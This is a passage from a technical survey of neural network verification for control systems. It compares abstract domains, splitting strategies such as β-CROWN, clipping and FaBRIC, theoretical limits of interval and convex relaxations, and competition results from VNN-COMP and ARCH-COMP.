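The simplest cut halves the range of one input coordinate. This narrows everything computed from that coordinate, including the sines and products in the plant. In the running example, a cut at the kink, which is at zero, makes the zonotope analysis exact, but bisection cuts there only by chance. If the interval is [−1.1, 1], its midpoint is −0.05, and the right half still contains the kink. The program can choose the coordinate with the widest range or the one with the greatest influence on the output. PyRAT, the zonotope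 tool, has a heuristic that makes this choice using the relational coefficients of its analysis.

Neuron splitting cuts at the kink, as the exact method for star sets does. One branch assumes that the neuron's input z is at least 0 and the other that it is at most 0, which removes the approximation error at that neuron. However, each branch covers only the inputs that give z the assumed sign. That region is rarely a box, but linear bound propagation takes its worst case over a box.

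β-CROWN, published in 2021, solves this problem with a multiplier. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give the underlying argument for a single constraint. Suppose the program needs a lower bound on a·x + c, and the branch allows only points with g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum over the whole box of

a·x + c + β(g·x + h)

is a valid bound for the branch. The added term is never positive at a permitted point, so it can only lower the value there. At points outside the branch it is positive, so a well-chosen β stops those points from determining the minimum.

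In the running example, the next state on the branch where the first neuron is on is 0.5x + 0.5 ReLU(−x). A lower line of slope 0 for the second neuron gives the lower bound 0.5x. Its minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.5, although the branch contains only x ≥ 0. Writing this constraint as −x ≤ 0, the program can minimise (0.5 − β)x instead, with β ≥ 0. At β = 0.5 the bound is 0, which is the true minimum for this branch.

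In a deep network, β-CROWN gives each split neuron its own multiplier and adds the resulting terms during back-substitution. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound, so β-CROWN can tune them by gradient steps, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. It needs no linear programming solver and can process many branches at once on a GPU.

Smooth activations have no kink, but the verifier can still split a neuron's range at a chosen value s, with z ≤ s in one branch and z ≥ s in the other. The curve is closer to a straight line over each part, so the split reduces the approximation error, but it doesn't remove it as splitting a ReLU at zero does.

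Closing one branch may also save work on others. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, uses a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of neuron signs is found to be impossible, the solver records a rule that excludes it, so later branches can't repeat the conflict.

### Few inputs and many neurons

Halving every input's range splits one region into 2ⁿ regions for n inputs. The quadcopter's six states give 64 regions, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, which is too many to halve them all, and halving only a few hardly changes the bounds. With that many inputs, neuron splitting is the practical choice, because the program can split just the few neurons that matter most for the claim.

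Controllers usually have few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, and the competition's networks that serve as safety certificates for control tasks have between two and six. Splitting one input's range can stabilise dozens of neurons, and it also tightens the plant model, which fixing a neuron's sign may not do at all. The case for splitting inputs is stronger in a closed loop, because each control step adds more neuron signs to fix while the number of initial state coordinates stays the same.

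Disturbances weaken this argument. A gust of wind in each round is a new unknown, so if the wind has two components, a loop of fifty rounds has 106 inputs instead of six. Splitting the initial set does not narrow the range of the gusts. A verifier could split that range too, but then the number of pieces would multiply with each round.

Tool developers mostly choose what to split based on the number of inputs or the size of the network. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Zhou and colleagues split inputs on ACAS Xu and their controller stability tasks, and neurons on image classifiers. CORA splits both at the same time. These choices are reasonable evidence of which split helps more, but comparing the two on the same controllers would be better evidence.

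The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network is written, as the two versions of one control law in the previous section showed. Relusplitter, a generator of competition problems, makes the same claim harder to prove by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons.

### Spending effort only where the claim is still open

Plain bisection discards useful information. Bounds that fail to prove a claim on a whole piece often prove it on part of it, and the program can remove that part before it cuts again.

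The running example with the limit of 0.7 needs no cut. The zonotope's two error terms add at most 0.25, so the next state can exceed 0.7 only if 0.5ε₁ exceeds 0.45, which requires x to be above 0.9. The program therefore analyses only [0.9, 1]. Neither neuron is unstable there, and the next state lies between 0.45 and 0.5, so the upper limit holds. The lower limit follows by symmetry. CORA's competition entry uses this kind of refinement, repeatedly enclosing the set of inputs that could still violate the claim, and also splits inputs and neurons.

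Clip-and-Verify does the same with linear bounds, in two versions. One, relaxed clipping, computes the smallest box around the part of the piece that is still unproved. For a single linear constraint, an exact formula gives each new side of the box. Relaxed clipping then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over this smaller box, without another pass through the network.

Complete clipping keeps the exact region instead of replacing it with a box, and uses it to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. Existing implementations of β-CROWN compute these ranges only once, at the start, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Zhou and colleagues rank the neurons by their likely effect on the final bound and refine the top ones. For each neuron and constraint, the best multiplier β lies at one of n breakpoints, and the program finds it by sorting them. With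 several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In their tests, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, at similar accuracy.

The table shows the effect on three benchmarks with input splitting. The first, lsnc, consists of stability claims about neural controllers. The third, nn4sys, comes from computer systems such as databases. "Relaxed" also changes the order of steps, so the program splits a piece before clipping the two halves.

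| Benchmark | Clipping | Pieces (millions) | Total time (s) | Time per piece (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 | 115 | 0.8 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 | 98 | 1.5 |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 | 84 | 15.8 |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 | 281 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2.6 | 150 | 59 |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1.5 | 169 | 110 |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 | 1,581 | 356 |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 | 1,166 | 507 |
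| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 | 2,846 | 1,329 |

On the stability benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of pieces by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, because each remaining piece took about twenty times as long. All three versions proved the same 40 claims. On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping left more pieces than complete clipping but was faster, and on nn4sys complete clipping was slower than no clipping at all. Comparing refinements only by the number of pieces can therefore be badly misleading.

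Precision mattered more on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove stability for quadrotor controllers over large regions of states, with a three-day limit. On one task, the version without clipping ran out of time, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion pieces and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a second quadrotor task with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. A verifier that splits billions of times gains from better bounds on each piece. But these claims, like those in the Scepter tests, cover only a single step of the control loop.

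### Letting the counterexample choose

In counterexample-guided refinement with star sets, a linear program can find a point in both the enclosure and the forbidden set. The coefficients of that point identify an input, which the verifier runs through the real network. If the run is safe, the verifier splits the neuron whose output under the relaxation differs most from its true output.

The running example with a gain of 1 shows one round of refinement. The triangle relaxation allows a next state of 0.5 instead of 0, and this extreme point occurs at x = 0, with the first neuron at 0 and the second at 0.5. A real ReLU outputs 0 there, so the error comes from the second neuron. Splitting that neuron cuts the star at x = 0. If the verifier then recomputes the first neuron's range, that neuron also has only one sign in each half, and the answer is exact. If it keeps the old range, the enclosure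 is still [−0.5, 0]. Outdated ranges can therefore lose part of the benefit of a good split. Complete clipping addresses this problem in linear bound propagation.

NNV, the star-set tool, refines the whole analysis instead of one neuron at a time. Its competition version first simulates a fixed number of inputs, then tries a loose star relaxation, a tighter one, and finally exact splitting where possible. This order saves time on easy claims. On hard ones, the failed attempts add time before a final step that may itself take hours, as it did for ACAS Xu in the tests by Antal and colleagues.

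A verifier can also change the domain itself during the search. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, an early tool of this kind for image classifiers. Charon starts with a gradient attack. If the attack fails, a learned function selects an abstract domain based on the network, the region and the point where the attack came closest to a violation. The choices include boxes, zonotopes, and sets of several boxes or zonotopes. If the proof fails, a second learned function decides where to cut the region, and Charon starts again on each half. The team trained both functions in advance on sample problems, using a search method that chooses the next settings to try from the results of earlier trials.

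Anderson and colleagues show why the choice matters with a small network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, and two output scores. The verifier must prove that the second score is always higher. Only the first hidden neuron is unstable. Charon takes its zonotope transformer from AI², and this transformer rejoins the two parts of a cut zonotope after the ReLU. The rejoined zonotope contains a point where both scores equal 1.2, so the proof fails. If the verifier keeps the two parts as separate zonotopes, neither contains an unsafe point and the proof succeeds.

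The example is now somewhat less convincing, because a better transformer removes the need for a pair of zonotopes. With the strip that DeepZ uses, a single zonotope shows that the second score exceeds the first by at least 0.1, which is the true minimum difference. When a proof fails and seems to need more pieces, a better transformer in the same domain may be enough.

Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, a tool based on intervals and input splitting, and 16.6 times as many as the solver Reluplex. These figures compare entire tools, so the gain from switching domains alone could be much smaller. Charon's learned choices also depend on the training problems, and a policy that works on image classifiers may work poorly for a closed loop, where the effect of a poor enclosure appears many rounds later.

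### Starting from both ends

In a closed loop, the enclosure is usually least accurate in the last rounds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the analysis forwards from the initial set for most of the horizon and backwards from the goal or forbidden set for the rest. It then tries to prove that the two analyses meet in the way the property requires.

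Avoid and reach claims need different backward sets. For an avoid claim, the verifier computes an outer set containing every state that might enter the forbidden set within the remaining rounds. The last forward enclosure must not touch this outer set, and no forward enclosure may touch the forbidden set. For a reach claim, the verifier computes an inner set from which every run is certain to reach the goal, and the last forward enclosure must lie entirely inside it.

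Backward analysis is difficult because the location of the earlier states is not known in advance. FaBRIC starts with the whole operating region and uses mixed-integer programs to find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among states that can reach the target. These values define a box that becomes the new region, which tightens the bounds on the network and plant. FaBRIC repeats this step until the box stops shrinking noticeably. On a model of a rigid aircraft's attitude, this reduced the volume of the outer set by a factor of about 200.

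To find an inner set, FaBRIC samples points in the outer set and keeps those whose forward enclosures lie in the target. It finds a large box among these points, then runs a forward analysis to certify it. In the running example, certifying each backward round with the same one-round zonotope gains no precision. The forward bound after six rounds is 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18, which is too large to prove a goal of |x| ≤ 0.1. Two backward rounds enlarge the goal to about 0.18, but the forward bound after the other four rounds is 0.32, so the proof still fails. The likelier benefit is speed, since each analysis can cover fewer rounds and so solve smaller optimisation problems.

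Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with a forward method that also uses mixed-integer programs. The table gives times in seconds for the largest of three controllers in each task. The forward method checks both claims in one run, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Task | Rounds (forward + backward) | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
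| Car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

On the car, each FaBRIC run was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as the forward run, depending on the size of the controller. Proving both claims was still two to four times as fast. On the cart, FaBRIC's extra work outweighed any saving. On the aircraft, FaBRIC helped with the avoid claim but took about twice as long for both claims together. The car has the longest horizon of the three, which may explain the result, but three tasks are too few to tell. The team chose the division between forward and backward rounds by hand and left automatic selection to future work.

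### What the verification competition shows

VNN-COMP weights all benchmarks equally and deducts fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one. The table gives each tool's share of the maximum score in the main track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

| Tool | Domain | Refinement | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | Input and neuron splitting, clipping, extra constraints | 98% | 98% |
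| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets | Branch and bound on a GPU | – | 95% |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | Input or neuron splitting | 77% | 76% |
| NeuralSAT | Abstraction within a logic solver | Neuron splitting with learned rules | 89% | 72% |
| NNV | Star sets | Successively tighter analyses | 50% | 48% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Both kinds of splitting, enclosing unsafe inputs | 62% | 44% |
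| SuperSimple | Linear bounds | None | – | 28% |
| nnenum | Star sets with zonotopes | Several levels of abstraction | 46% | 20% |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. SuperSimple uses the same kind of linear bounds as the winner, and its low score shows how little those bounds achieve here without refinement. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines several domains. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so the effort of implementing many domains in one tool may no longer be much of an obstacle.

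However, the scores are a poor way to rank domains. CORA entered only about half of the 2026 benchmarks, and NeuralSAT proved more claims than PyRAT but lost points for 94 wrong answers. Only about a tenth of the 3,373 problems in the main track concern control, and many of the others involve image classifiers. None of the problems requires carrying an enclosure through many rounds of a loop.

On control networks, the differences between domains are less consistent. Zhou and colleagues list earlier competition results for ACAS Xu, where nnenum settled 139 cases with star sets, α,β-CROWN 138 with linear bounds, PyRAT 137 with zonotopes, and CORA 134. NNV also uses star sets but settled only 70, so the quality of the implementation and the refinement evidently mattered more than the choice of domain. The gap between PyRAT and α,β-CROWN was wider on the stability benchmark for neural controllers,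 where they settled 15 and 40 cases, but these tools also differ in more than their domains.

### An experiment that could decide

A richer shape is worthwhile if it reduces the error by more than splitting could in the same time. If the error shrinks in proportion to the width of a piece, halving the error by uniform splitting takes 2ⁿ pieces, where n is the number of states. With six states, a shape that halves the error is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 64 times as long per piece. If the error shrinks with the square of the width, as it does for some linear approximations, the limit is 8 times. With twelve states, the two limits are 4,096 and 64. Splitting only the pieces that need it lowers these limits by an amount that depends on the problem.

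An experiment could measure the trade-off directly by running several domains on the same loops and the same machine, letting each one split, and recording the total time to a verdict instead of the number of pieces. It would have to vary the number of states, the horizon and the size of the disturbances separately, since each affects splitting differently. The comparison of Chebyshev and Taylor polynomials described earlier came close, but it tried splitting in a closed loop on only one system, which had two states. The annual competition for closed-loop verifiers has larger systems and reports how many pieces some tools needed, but each team chooses its own splits and settings.

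The two views lead to different predictions. If using small pieces is more effective, boxes should keep their advantage in total time as the horizon grows, at least for systems with few states. If the links between state and action are essential, the number of boxes needed should rise too quickly with the horizon for any GPU to compensate. The running example supports the second prediction when the verifier splits only at the start, and the first when it can split again in every round.

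## What no amount of tuning within a domain can prove

Splitting removes false alarms by giving the domain smaller sets to enclose. Without splitting, an engineer can still tune many things, including the transformers, the slopes of the linear bounds and even the way the network is written. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems about how far such tuning can go. These theorems cover only the network itself, from inputs to outputs, so applying them to a control loop requires a separate argument.

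### Boxes can come arbitrarily close

Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks compute it exactly:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, a box analysis of the first network returns [−1, 2]. For the second it returns [0, 1], the true range, because the outer ReLU sets negative values to zero before they can widen the bounds.

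Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that clipping of this kind works for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region. For any tolerance δ > 0 there is a ReLU network such that, for every input box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ computed interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B.

The proof divides the range of f into slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each. This network adds up steep-sided bumps, each covering a grid box on which f lies above the slice, and clips the sum at 1. If f lies well above the slice throughout B, a single bump covers all of B, and the clipped sum is exactly 1 even in interval arithmetic. If f lies well below the slice, every bump is exactly 0. Only slices near l and u remain uncertain, at most two at each end, so the error at each end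 is at most δ.

The theorem does not show how to train such a network, and the network constructed in the proof is enormous. With each of the quadcopter's six state variables divided into ten grid cells, there are about 28 billion boxes made of whole cells, and any of them may need its own bump.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. It also shows that no construction can be efficient in general. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, finding the range of a network with outputs between 0 and 1, to within any tolerance below 1/2, is harder than the NP-complete problems. If networks could be rewritten efficiently so that boxes become accurate, one box pass on the rewritten network would solve that problem. The same argument rules out an efficient rewriting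 for any other domain with a fast analysis.

### Three points that defeat intervals

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict the first. Its dataset has three points on a line: −2 and 2 with a negative label, and 0 with a positive one. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. The goal is a single network for which interval analysis can prove, for every radius ε below 1, that the sign is correct throughout the interval of radius ε around each point. No ReLU network of any size or shape achieves this.

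A family of small networks shows what goes wrong. For any k ≥ 1, the output of

1 − ReLU(kx − k + 1) − ReLU(−kx − k + 1)

is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so the classification is correct at every radius below 1. Around 0, however, interval arithmetic subtracts the worst case of both neurons, although they are never on together. Its lower bound is positive only for ε below 1 − 1/(2k). That limit is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.9 for k = 5 and 0.99 for k = 50. Steeper sides push it towards 1, but no k reaches every radius below 1.

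The general proof starts from two different inputs that share an output: any suitable network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because the sign changes there. Mirman and colleagues follow this pair through the network's operations. For addition, if y₁ + y₂ is 0 at two different points, it is also 0 halfway between them, so a box strictly smaller than the one around both points still contains a pair that sums to 0. Tracing such boxes back to the input gives an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) on which interval analysis cannot exclude an output of 0. A later version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), states the general principle that no network for a non-invertible function makes interval analysis precise everywhere.

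The two theorems are compatible because they fix the network and the radius in opposite orders. To get a proof at radius 0.9, an engineer can apply the approximation theorem to the function 1 − |x| with δ = 0.05. The function is at least 0.1 on [−0.9, 0.9], so the computed lower bound is at least 0.05. A radius of 0.99 needs a smaller δ and a different network. The impossibility theorem starts with a fixed network and shows that the proof fails at some radius. A safety claim normally comes with a known margin, so the approximation theorem describes the engineer's situation better.

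The number of layers matters too. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the output at each point must be exactly 1 or −1. For a network with one hidden layer, interval analysis cannot prove the classification at radius α if there are at least 2/α + 5 points. At radius 0.5, the proof fails with nine or more points, even though the intervals around them are 1 unit apart.

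### Exact answers in one variable and in two

Richer domains do better on functions of one variable. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call an analysis precise if it returns the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. They ask which continuous piecewise-linear functions can be represented by at least one network that has a precise analysis.

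| Analysis | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every piecewise-linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | not settled |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | not settled |
| All neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

A tighter relaxation is also precise for more of the networks that represent a given function. A convex function with ten kinks can be written with one ReLU per kink. Each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its kink, which gives 1,024 networks. The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, but a relaxation with the lower slope fixed at 0 is precise for only one network of a similar form.

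With two inputs, even the triangle fails on a function as simple as the larger of x and y. This function equals y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives

max(x, y) ≤ 0.5(x + y) + 0.5,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the function symmetrically, with one neuron for x − y and another for y − x, gives 1.5 again.

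Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has a precise triangle analysis. Any such network is linear on finitely many pieces, so the diagonal x = y passes through a small square in which each ReLU's input either keeps its sign or changes sign exactly on the diagonal. Within that square, the network can be replaced by y + ReLU(x − y) without loosening the analysis, and the calculation above shows that the analysis is still imprecise. No single-neuron relaxation is tighter than the triangle, so the result applies to all of them.

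However, the error can be small. On a square of width h it is h/2, so bisecting the inputs reduces it but never to zero. Splitting the neuron removes it in one step, because the function is x where x ≥ y and y elsewhere, and neither exceeds 1.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Until 2019, it was unclear how much precision practical verifiers lost by relaxing each neuron separately. That year, Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that one framework covers all the relaxed verifiers of the time that used linear programming or linear bounds. They also proved that dual methods, which use multipliers to bound the optimum from the other side, have the same limit on precision as this framework. Tuning the slopes of linear bounds can approach this limit but not pass it.

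They then computed the limit for image classifiers. This requires solving two linear programs per neuron for each image, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits. An attack gives a lower bound on the share of images that a small change can cause the network to misclassify, and verifiers give upper bounds. The exact solver was limited to an hour per image and did not always finish.

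| Training | Pixel change | Attack | Exact solver | Triangle, solved to optimality | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provability | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving the relaxation perfectly improved on the fast bounds by about ten percentage points in the first two rows, but left most of the gap to the attack. In a second test, on ten digits per network, the smallest harmful change the attack found in ordinary networks was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could prove harmless. For networks trained to be easy to verify, the factor was below 1.5, so the barrier was a serious problem only for the ordinary networks.

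Verifiers have since passed this limit by using methods outside the framework. Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces and relaxes each neuron again on every piece. Other tools add constraints on several neurons at once, or cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that splitting, cutting planes and clipping typically become less effective as the input set grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly.

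### Several neurons at once

In the example with two inputs, adding the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y makes the bound exact. If x is greater than y, then ReLU(x − y) = x − y, which is at most 1 − y because x ≤ 1. Otherwise it is 0, which is at most 1 − y because y ≤ 1. Adding y to both sides of the inequality gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. The triangle does not imply the added inequality because it relates the neuron's output only to its input, x − y, and not to y separately.

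Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask what such constraints can achieve with unlimited computing power. They study an ideal method that computes the smallest convex set for every layer, with all its neurons together. It still fails on this pair of neurons, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

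The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but whenever both neurons are on, their sum is at most 1. Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the neurons can produce. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the result is 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make this error arbitrarily large.

Constraints that span several layers do not solve the problem in general, even if a method computes the smallest convex set for any block of consecutive layers up to 99 per cent of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues show this by separating the two halves of the example with layers that only copy their inputs, adding such layers until no block contains enough of both halves. The method then has to pass a convex set from one half to the other, and the error returns. They extend the result to sigmoid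 and tanh networks, and all their proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

Multi-neuron constraints still have two provable advantages. First, every piecewise-linear function, of any number of variables, can be represented by a network that the ideal layer-by-layer method bounds exactly. For single-neuron relaxations, some of these functions have no such network. The construction for the ideal method is impractical, though, because it appends a clipping stage that uses the exact bounds verification is meant to compute. Second, in branch and bound, the ideal method never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case over the order of splits, and it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, the theorem covers only the number of pieces, and the ideal method takes much longer to bound each one.

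### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU with input v and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. The last condition makes the description exact, but it contains products, which linear inequalities can only approximate. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two quantities with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The entries need not equal the products they replace, as long as the matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the quantities, computed from the entries, is never negative. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang applied this idea to ReLU networks in 2018.

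*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, whose intended uses include neural network controllers. The relaxation describes each neuron by its output z and the gap z − v. Neither is ever negative, so their products cannot be negative either, and the relaxation therefore requires every entry in the matrix to be non-negative.

The running example with a gain of 1, where every state moves to 0 in one round, shows the effect. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), with gaps n = p − x and m = q + x. The next state, x − p + q, equals q − n. The ReLU conditions are pn = 0 and qm = 0, and substituting m = q + p − n gives

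q² = qn − qp and n² = qn − nm.

Since qp and nm cannot be negative, q² and n² are both at most qn. Therefore (q − n)² ≤ 0, so q = n and the next state is exactly 0. The triangle relaxation gave [−0.5, 0.5]. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation gives the same interval because it doesn't require qp and nm to be non-negative.

A stricter condition on the matrix makes the relaxation exact for every ReLU network, but checking that condition is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative version is easier to solve and often just as good. Zhang and colleagues tested it on small random networks with two inputs and compared its bounds with those from an exact solver. On their main test network, which had ten hidden neurons, the bounds matched in 95 per cent of cases.

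Each iteration of the standard solution method takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix size. On a toy network, the method ran out of memory at eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, which leaves far fewer unknowns, and the solution time grew roughly linearly. But this smaller problem is no longer convex, so a local optimum is a sound bound only if it is certified to be global, which requires solving another semidefinite program as large as the original. Unless that certificate can be computed faster, the method saves little time on a complete proof. It is also unclear whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

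A hierarchy of larger semidefinite programs, based on sums of squares of polynomials, converges to the exact answer as the permitted degree rises, but the programs grow rapidly. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) proves that the second level is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. The proof requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron, and that in each such pair, the inputs a neuron does not share can switch it on or off whatever the values of the shared ones. Controllers rarely meet these conditions because their first-layer neurons normally all take the same measurements as input, and even the two neurons of the running example fail to meet them.

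Chiu and colleagues build part of the semidefinite approach into linear bound propagation. Their input sets are balls, which boxes fit poorly because the corners of a box around a ball in six dimensions lie about 2.4 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier version of the method enclosed each layer's inputs in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which loses precision in the same way as re-boxing a rotated square. The new version keeps the tilted image and replaces the semidefinite condition with a simpler, sufficient one that can be computed on a GPU. On five image classifiers, it raised the share of images with proofs by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best existing methods. Full semidefinite programs remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, but few controllers are that large.

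### What carries over to a loop

The approximation theorems are much less useful in a control loop, because they depend on being able to rewrite the whole function, and an engineer can't rewrite the plant. In the running example, the dependency loss occurs when the plant adds the action to the state, so it remains even if the network's bounds are exact.

Each round also adds a small error. Suppose, generously, that one network represents an entire round, including the plant, with a single state variable, and that its interval bounds are accurate to δ. If the true loop halves the distance between states in every round, the accumulated error stays below 2δ. If it stretches that distance by 10 per cent, the error can reach about 1,160δ after fifty rounds.

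The impossibility theorems carry over more directly when the plant is affine, because fifty rounds then form one very deep ReLU network. Salman and colleagues warn that errors building up from layer to layer can be a problem for very deep and recurrent networks. A method that computes the best convex set for each round covers only a fiftieth of this network's depth at a time. Mao and colleagues' result implies that such a method fails completely on some networks, though a particular controller need not be one of them.

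The hardness results are also about the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that this worst-case hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights, since it persists after small random changes to them. But the theorem does not rule out fast exact algorithms for networks with a fixed number of inputs or few unstable neurons. Many controllers have few inputs, although each new disturbance, such as a gust of wind, adds more when the control loop is unrolled.

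Some safe control loops cannot be verified with a single convex set per round. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting states and on the right from others. Any convex set that contains both groups of positions at the moment of passing also contains points between them, where the obstacle stands. A verifier that keeps a single box, zonotope, octagon or star for that round must therefore raise a false alarm, however tight its transformers are. Rewriting the network cannot help, because the true reachable set itself has a gap. The verifier has to split the set or use a domain that allows nonconvex shapes.

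## The same control problems under different domains

The theorems in the previous section describe worst cases, and most cover only the network's output. They don't show which domain proves the most about a controller that drives a plant for many rounds. The best evidence on this comes from an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). Sasaki and colleagues published the latest results, for four tools and twelve control problems, in July 2026.

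### Four tools on one server

Each team packs its tool into a software container, and an automated system runs all the containers on the same server, as Holzinger and Ladner describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026). The server has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, so the plants and the number of rounds account for much of the difficulty.

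| Tool | Domain for the network | Domain for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Boxes or polytopes |

Three of the four tools use one domain for the network and another for the plant, and no team entered a tool that uses octagons or plain boxes throughout. The competition therefore compares combinations of domains, along with all the other differences between the tools.

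### Where the order changes

The next table gives times in seconds for eight claims. Where a team split the initial set, the number of pieces is in brackets. Immrax comes later because it solved a slightly different problem.

| Claim | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
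| Same cart, sigmoid controller | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Same cart, ReLU controller with tanh output | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Car steering to a goal | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |

The quadrotor has twelve states, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Its controller has three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or fifty control steps. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues do not mention splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long, even though it split only four of the six uncertain ranges. JuliaReach could prove the claim only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower, and covering the full initial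 set would take a trillion pieces of that size.

CORA's result warrants some caution because Wang and colleagues earlier found simulated quadrotor runs outside the sets CORA computed. Sasaki and colleagues report no such problem, and CROWN-Reach got the same verdict with different methods, so the claim itself is probably true.

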